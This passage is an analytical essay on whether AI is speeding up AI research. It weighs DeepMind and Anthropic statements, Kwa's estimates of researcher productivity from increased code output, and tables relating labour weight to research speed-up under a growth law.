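Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Under the growth law, both statements can be true, although they seem to conflict.

With Davidson and Houlden's medians, software doubles four times a year, and each doubling makes further improvements harder to find. If research input stayed fixed, the growth rate would halve within those four doublings. Research input would have to triple to keep progress steady. Extra staff and chips could supply some of that increase, and AI could supply the rest. AI could therefore be contributing even if the growth rate doesn't change, and a faster rate could come mostly from the extra staff and chips.

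The statements are relevant to both research input and how quickly ideas get harder to find, but separating the two would require yearly figures for staff and experimental computing power. There are also simpler explanations, since the interview may have concerned newer models than the October report did, and the phrase "a major factor" doesn't give a measured amount.

### Eight times as much code

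Anthropic's most widely repeated figure is that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. The company is inconsistent about the baseline, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2025 in one passage and with 2024 in another. It says output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, so the two baselines differ only because of 2025, when output rose to about 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter. Even if output had been that high all year, the five-year average would be only 1.3 times the 2024 level, so "eight times" could mean at most about ten times the output of 2024.

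The value of the code matters more than the baseline. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If coding and other work have equal weight, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

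Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their time, and AI would have to make them code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If the elasticity is 2, they would raise coding to about 83% of their time and would need a speed-up of only 4.8. Kwa's equations give an overall gain of 2.7 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

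But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it might have very little value. The table applies discounts like these. The last column uses Greenblatt's estimate, which Kwa cites, that labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and computing power has the rest.

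| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher's productivity | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As valuable per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same work | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's central estimate for a researcher's productivity is about 2.5. This could be too low because AI also helps with work other than coding, or too high if researchers write more code than is useful because AI has made coding more enjoyable. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Rush objected to changing one's mind so much because of a single measure.

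The staff's own estimates are higher. In a poll of 130 people in March 2026, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive. By October, users of the best internal model reported a factor of about 12, according to The Indian Express. Under the growth law, these higher estimates can be evidence against a takeoff. If researchers became 12 times as productive and research sped up only 1.7 times, then labour has little weight in the growth law and something else, probably computing power for experiments, is holding research back.

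The next table shows the weight of labour α that would make each estimate consistent with a speed-up of 1.7, and the resulting r if λ and β stay at Davidson and Houlden's medians.

| Researcher's productivity | Weight of labour, α | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times, from Kwa's calculation | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| 4 times, from the March poll | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| 12 times, from the October reports | 0.21 | 0.5 |

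The last row is too pessimistic because the best internal model was available for only part of the year over which METR measured progress. All three rows also depend on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Still, the results range from clear acceleration to a clear fizzle when only one number changes. Anthropic could measure that number by giving randomly chosen teams last year's model for a few months, keeping their computing power the same, and comparing how much their research improves the software.
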